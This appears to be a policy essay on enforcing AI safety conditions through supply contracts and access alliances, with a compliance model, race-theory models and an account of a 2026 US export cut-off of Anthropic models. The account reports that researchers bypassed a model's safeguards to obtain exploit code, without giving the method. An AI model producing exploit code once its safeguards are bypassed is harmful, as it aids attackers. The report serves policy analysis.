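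An AI access alliance could enforce safety obligations through its supply contracts. The supplier would not be allowed to offer a model until an independent laboratory had tested it against the current safety standard and published a summary of the results. The alliance would choose the laboratory and pay it from members' fees, whatever the result. Before launch, the recipient would test the model on at least 1,000 local cases and send the results to the laboratory, which would have 30 days to object. Both parties would have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious injuries and any widespread failure of the model's safeguards, to a safety panel within 72 hours of learning of them. Patients, health workers and regulators would also be able to report incidents. If either party missed a test or a report, the recipient would have to stop opening new sites until that party had put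 the matter right. If the panel found a serious danger, it would be able to order the supplier to correct, restrict or withdraw the model, and the supplier would have to provide a safe earlier version in the meantime if one existed. Either party would have 30 days to appeal to an arbitrator, who would have to decide within 60 days, and the panel's order would stand until then. No party or alliance member would be allowed to suspend access on any other ground, except for non-payment or after 180 days' notice.

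Suppose nurses notice that the model treats chest pain as less urgent when patients describe it in a local dialect. The ministry reports this within three days. The laboratory reproduces the error from the hosted records and tells the Panel, which orders the supplier to send every chest-pain case straight to a nurse until it has fixed the fault. The clinics keep using the model for everything else. The supplier thinks the order is too broad and appeals, but the order stays in force to protect patients while the arbitrator decides.

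The Panel could have five members serving single six-year terms, none of them from the supplier, the ministry or the coalition's staff. It would still be only partly independent, because the ten governments would appoint it. Letting patients report incidents would give people outside the coalition a role in enforcement, much like FAO's under the seed treaty.

The clause would also need more testing laboratories than now exist. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the skill to test American models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes their export, so it should not be the only laboratory on the list.

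Paragraph 7 would be the hardest to get. The supplier could promise never to cut off the ministry for political reasons, but its own government could order it to do so the next day, as Washington ordered Anthropic in June. Only that government could rule this out, by signing the agreement itself. It would almost certainly ask for a national security exception, and the ministry would then want to know who decides what counts as national security.

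## Would the threat to withdraw AI access be believed?

A health ministry that signs such a clause gets a model it values, then pays every year for tests, reports and staff. It could save that money by ignoring these duties. Whether it keeps its promises depends partly on how much it would lose by breaking them and how likely that loss is.

### A compliance condition

Let *V* be the value of access to the recipient, *A* the value of its outside option and *c* the cost of compliance. If the recipient breaks the condition, the alliance detects the breach with probability *p* and then withdraws access with probability *q*. The recipient may also lose access, with probability *r*, for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as a quarrel between governments.

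A recipient that complies pays *c* and keeps access unless the unrelated cut-off happens. On average it ends up with (1 − r)V + rA − c. A recipient that breaks the condition saves *c* but faces two ways of losing access, and ends up with (1 − r)[(1 − pq)V + pqA] + rA. Subtracting one from the other shows that the recipient does better by complying if

(1 − r) × p × q × (V − A) ≥ c

Suppose V is 10, A is 4, c is 2, p is 0.8, q is 0.5 and r is zero. The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4, which exceeds 2, so the recipient complies. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI alliance, but they show that a modest change can reverse the decision.

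| Change from the first case | Left side | Does the recipient comply? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | Yes |
| Outside option rises from 4 to 6 | 1.6 | No |
| Chance of an unrelated cut-off rises from 0 to 0.25 | 1.8 | No |
| Chance of punishment falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 1.92 | No |
| Chance of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 1.8 | No |

Frequent cut-offs unrelated to compliance weaken the threat, because a recipient that may lose access whatever it does gains less from behaving well. They also encourage it to arrange a backup. If r is 0.1, the left side is 2.16 and the recipient still complies. If it then pays for a backup that raises A to 5, the left side falls to 1.8 and it stops complying.

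A smaller penalty can work better than a full cut-off if the alliance is more willing to use it. Suppose a freeze on new clinics means a loss of 3 for the recipient and follows nine in ten detected breaches. If the alliance detects 80% of breaches, the expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.16, which is enough to secure compliance. This is probably part of why the FAA's freeze on foreign airlines' new routes has worked.

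The calculation leaves out a recipient's own reasons to be careful. A ministry that wants to avoid harming patients benefits from testing the model, so *c* should be the cost of compliance minus that benefit. For some duties *c* will be negative, and the ministry will comply without any threat. The condition matters for duties that mainly protect others, such as people in other countries whom a stolen or misused model could harm.

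### Detection has a price

The supplier of a hosted model can raise *p* by keeping records, but customers may dislike that. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

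A hospital might have to change its privacy rules before accepting such a policy, which would raise *c* along with *p*. In the first case above, raising *p* to 0.95 lifts the left side to 2.85, but the recipient stops complying if the records also raise its costs to 3. Records also leave out much of what a safety condition covers. They could show that a triage model gave bad advice, but probably not whether a nurse checked it.

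### What else could a recipient use?

How good a recipient's alternatives are depends on the task. After the US government cut off foreign users from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic tested other models on the task that had caused the alarm, finding a set of software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was arguing that its model had done nothing unusual, and the tests covered only one narrow task. Still, the tests suggest that a recipient that lost the strongest model would often lose little on routine work.

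Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A health ministry could probably run a good triage service on a model that is a few months old, but a bank or power company defending itself against attackers with the newest models might not be able to wait. For most safety conditions on ordinary uses, then, *A* is close to *V*, and the threat to withdraw access is weak. The threat is strongest for the most capable systems, where safety also matters most.

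Rival suppliers raise *A* too, because an agency with two models can do without one of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited more than three months for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

But this protects ENISA better against a company than against Washington, because both suppliers are American. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that in late June the administration also got OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved. To avoid depending on the American government's permission, a recipient needs a foreign supplier or a downloaded copy, which nobody can switch off.

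Chips are harder to replace, so threatening to withhold them should work better, at least for a while. But the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that tight limits on everyone would give other countries a strong reason to support Chinese chip-making. A supplier that often used the threat would then face a higher *A* in later years. Common terms among suppliers would slow this, as they did for nuclear exports, but China and the United States have shown little sign of agreeing on any.

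### Would the supplier follow through?

The largest attempt to attach conditions to AI access was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It covered exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get none of these exports, and most countries were in between.

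In the middle group, a company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country had a cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which could double if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data centre operators could exceed the limits if they met strict security standards and reported regularly. Big American cloud companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The rule gave foreign governments a reason to adopt American security standards, but it did not require anyone to show that a model was safe to use.

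The Carnegie article, published a week before the rule was due to take effect, said the rule aimed to control the technology, promote American exports and gain leverage over other governments. It recommended keeping the tiers and fixing their faults. For example, the rule gave middle-tier countries no way to join the top tier of close allies. A country that met every condition could get a larger allowance but not full access, which reduced the reward for good conduct.

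On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Governments that had begun to prepare for it gained nothing from their preparations. Repealing a rule is different from leaving a violator unpunished, so the episode is only indirect evidence about *q*. But it gives recipients a reason to wait before spending money to meet the next American condition, because the administration that sets it, or its successor, may drop it.

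#### The Gulf deals

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week. The White House announced that the United Arab Emirates would align its national security rules with American ones, including strong protections against diversion of technology. The Emirates would also invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That was ten times the old rule's three-year national cap, although American companies would run about four-fifths of the chips and might have qualified for exemptions.

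The first shipments were much slower than the announcement suggested. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Washington had issued some licences after the Emirates made firm plans to invest a matching sum in the United States. The larger approvals for G42 and Humain came in November.

The delay suggests that *q* is not always low. American officials held back valuable exports until they got the investment they wanted. The published security terms are vaguer, and because officials have never asked for a safety test, it is hard to predict whether they would delay a sale over a missed one.

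Bargaining country by country could also turn access into a reward for weakening safety rules. The Carnegie article lists demands that the United States might make in return for chips, including that the other government loosen its regulation of American technology companies. According to the article, the State and Commerce Departments also probably lack the staff for dozens of such negotiations and thousands of licences. The Biden administration needed months to help arrange Microsoft's deal with G42, and it never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. An overworked department would probably also be slow to notice that a recipient had broken its terms, and even slower to respond.

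### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April 2026 and gave a preview to a limited group of organisations, eventually about 200, under Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular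 frontier model.

#### The reason for the order

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that a separate jailbreak had appeared on X on 10 June.

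Officials had some reason to act quickly, because Anthropic had warned that Mythos could find flaws that malicious hackers might use, and Fable 5 shared the same underlying model. But the order did not fit the danger well, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American user. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration code. The company argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

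#### Who got access back, and when

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks a model's requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The order therefore led to a change in the supplier's safeguards within three weeks. It is unclear how much this improved safety, since weaker models without the new classifier could already do the same work.

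Europe waited much longer for Mythos 5. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that European access started on 2 June and returned on 1 July, but that seems to be true only of Fable 5's return. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after the controls ended. ENISA began testing it in September, without access to the newer version 5.1. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had agreed in principle in June to give the agency access, so the order probably interrupted an arrangement that had not yet taken effect. Negotiations over what ENISA could do with the model also caused some of the delay.

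Who lost access had nothing to do with conduct. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos preview throughout. No one accused ENISA or any foreign hospital, bank or school of breaking a rule. From the recipients' point of view, the whole episode belongs in *r*, even though the government acted because of a security concern about the supplier.

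#### How large is r?

One episode is not enough to estimate a probability, but the condition also holds if *r* is the share of time that a recipient is cut off. Fable 5 was down for about two and a half weeks, or 5 per cent of a year. If that happened every year, the left side in the first example would fall only from 2.4 to 2.28, and the recipient would still comply. ENISA's delay was about three months, or a quarter of a year. If that happened every year, the recipient in the same example would not comply.

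This probably understates the damage, because an unexpected interruption does more harm than the lost days alone, especially if a service depends on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call on a restricted model and to prepare to switch it off or send the work elsewhere. Companies that do so will recover faster next time and will have less to fear from a supplier that threatens to cut them off for unsafe conduct.

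On the other hand, the government restored most access quickly, and Anthropic has since agreed to let officials test its strongest models before release. Both may make another sudden order less likely. Bove still says the government could turn the models off again, and describes this as a risk for Anthropic's planned share sale.

### What binds the supplier?

A supply contract cannot stop the supplier's own government from ordering a cut-off. After June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, but it promised foreign customers nothing comparable.

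One of Anthropic's proposals could help to restrain governments. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone can find out about it.

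If Anthropic's tests are right, the June technique would score low on the first part. A government that promised to act only above an agreed score would make its orders more predictable and reduce *r*. No government has yet made that promise. Anthropic has also asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but companies take part voluntarily, and the framework was unfinished when the cut-off happened.

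#### The White House accord

In November 2026 the law firm Arnold & Porter described the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

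Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can do useful work before then by checking whether a company follows its own policies. But a company will prefer an auditor whose approach it likes, and the standards may then reflect what the auditors already do.

The accord has no legal force of its own, the companies choose the people who check them, and the penalty for a breach is unclear. It may still be more than symbolic, because the government that asked for the commitments can also stop a company's exports overnight, as it did in June. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but the pressure depends on the administration's priorities at the time. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily when officials asked.

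*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares how societies have governed dangerous technologies. It concludes that professional norms, company promises and other governance below the national level reduce some risks but fail when the reward for harmful conduct outweighs the disapproval it attracts. Voluntary commitments between companies racing to release models seem a clear example. The study also finds that national rules weaken when countries compete to be lenient. For powerful military technologies, the only multilateral approach with a strong historical record is non-proliferation combined with norms on use.

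#### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", a commitment between states, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The G20 is a good place to try because its members include the United States and China, the two countries whose governments can order most of the world's advanced AI to be cut off. It is also a difficult place, because it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain would therefore be asking others to accept independent checks that it has not yet made compulsory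 at home.

The subjects announced so far for the Compact do not include continued access. If "beneficial use" came to include a promise not to cut off another country's services without stated grounds and notice, the Compact would address the part of the problem that companies cannot solve. The United States would probably want a national security exception to that promise too.

#### The law of the buyer's market

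Large markets can impose obligations on foreign suppliers without an alliance. The EU has been able to enforce its AI Act against the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales. The Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 the following month, after 30 members of the European Parliament had demanded access. The Commission has not said whether the pressure led Anthropic to grant it.

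European law can make a supplier submit to testing, which counts as a binding safety condition, but it does much less to secure supply. If the Commission had fined Anthropic in June for withholding Mythos 5, the company could have avoided the fine only by breaking American law. Smaller countries can't even make a supplier submit to testing, because it could leave their markets at little cost.

### Does sharing slow a race or speed it up?

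The discussion so far has assumed that the recipient is only a customer. If it is also a rival trying to build the same technology, withdrawing access might push it to race harder, and granting access might help it catch up. Researchers have built several formal models of when a leader can reduce the danger by sharing.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states competing to reach a breakthrough in AI. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. The leader can share some of its discoveries. In the bargain they examine, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing. Accidents become rarer because only the leader experiments, and the laggard receives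 only discoveries the leader has already tried.

In one worked example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. If the laggard is two discoveries behind, both states keep the bargain. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer a threat. In other cases, a large gap is enough to prevent a race because the laggard gives up. When even minor AI advances are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

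In this model, paying a laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing technology with it. The leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to be caught, and the laggard knows this from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

This creates a problem for the compliance condition, because a recipient with a good outside option has less reason to obey. Yet the same option makes the supplier honour its side. If members depended completely on the alliance, it could easily enforce its safety conditions, but they could not hold it to its own commitments. Both sides therefore benefit if members have some outside option, though the model does not determine how good that option should be.

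#### Catching up can raise or lower the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when states use a risky technology before they understand it. Two states learn about the technology over time, and in each period either can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. How much a state loses if its rival wins depends on how hostile the two are to each other.

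If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap through sharing makes disaster more likely. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to make up for being behind, so letting it catch up makes the race safer. For example, helping a friendly state reach the frontier could add a new risk, while giving the same help to a hostile and capable state might remove one.

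Safer technology can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, when one state leads and the other lags, neither deploys the powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both always use it. A safety improvement from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall, because both states would respond by using the technology. A large enough improvement would make everyone safer. An alliance that shares safety research between rivals would do well to also agree on limits to deployment.

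Knowledge about rivals has mixed effects too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. States that learn more about each other's capabilities may discover that they are evenly matched and compete harder, or that one is far ahead and relax. The inspections and published evaluations that make a safety condition enforceable could therefore intensify a close race.

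Some evidence suggests that people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game differs greatly from a government's decision about a military system, but the result supports the concern that withholding technology can make a rival more reckless.

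Each model has only two states, and *The IAEA Solution* leaves out spending on safety. The models fit the United States and China far better than the United States and Kenya, because Kenya is not racing to build a frontier AI model. An alliance can share hosted AI models with members like Kenya without worrying much about racing. It needs to be more careful with chips and weights, which would help a country build its own systems, and with any member that might become a competitor.

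Stafford and Trager suggest that one simple way to share with a competitor is to hand over all research up to a certain date. An AI alliance could do something similar by releasing a model's weights after a fixed delay, once testers had found that the older model no longer gave attackers anything new. Members would know in advance what they would get, and no supplier could take it back.
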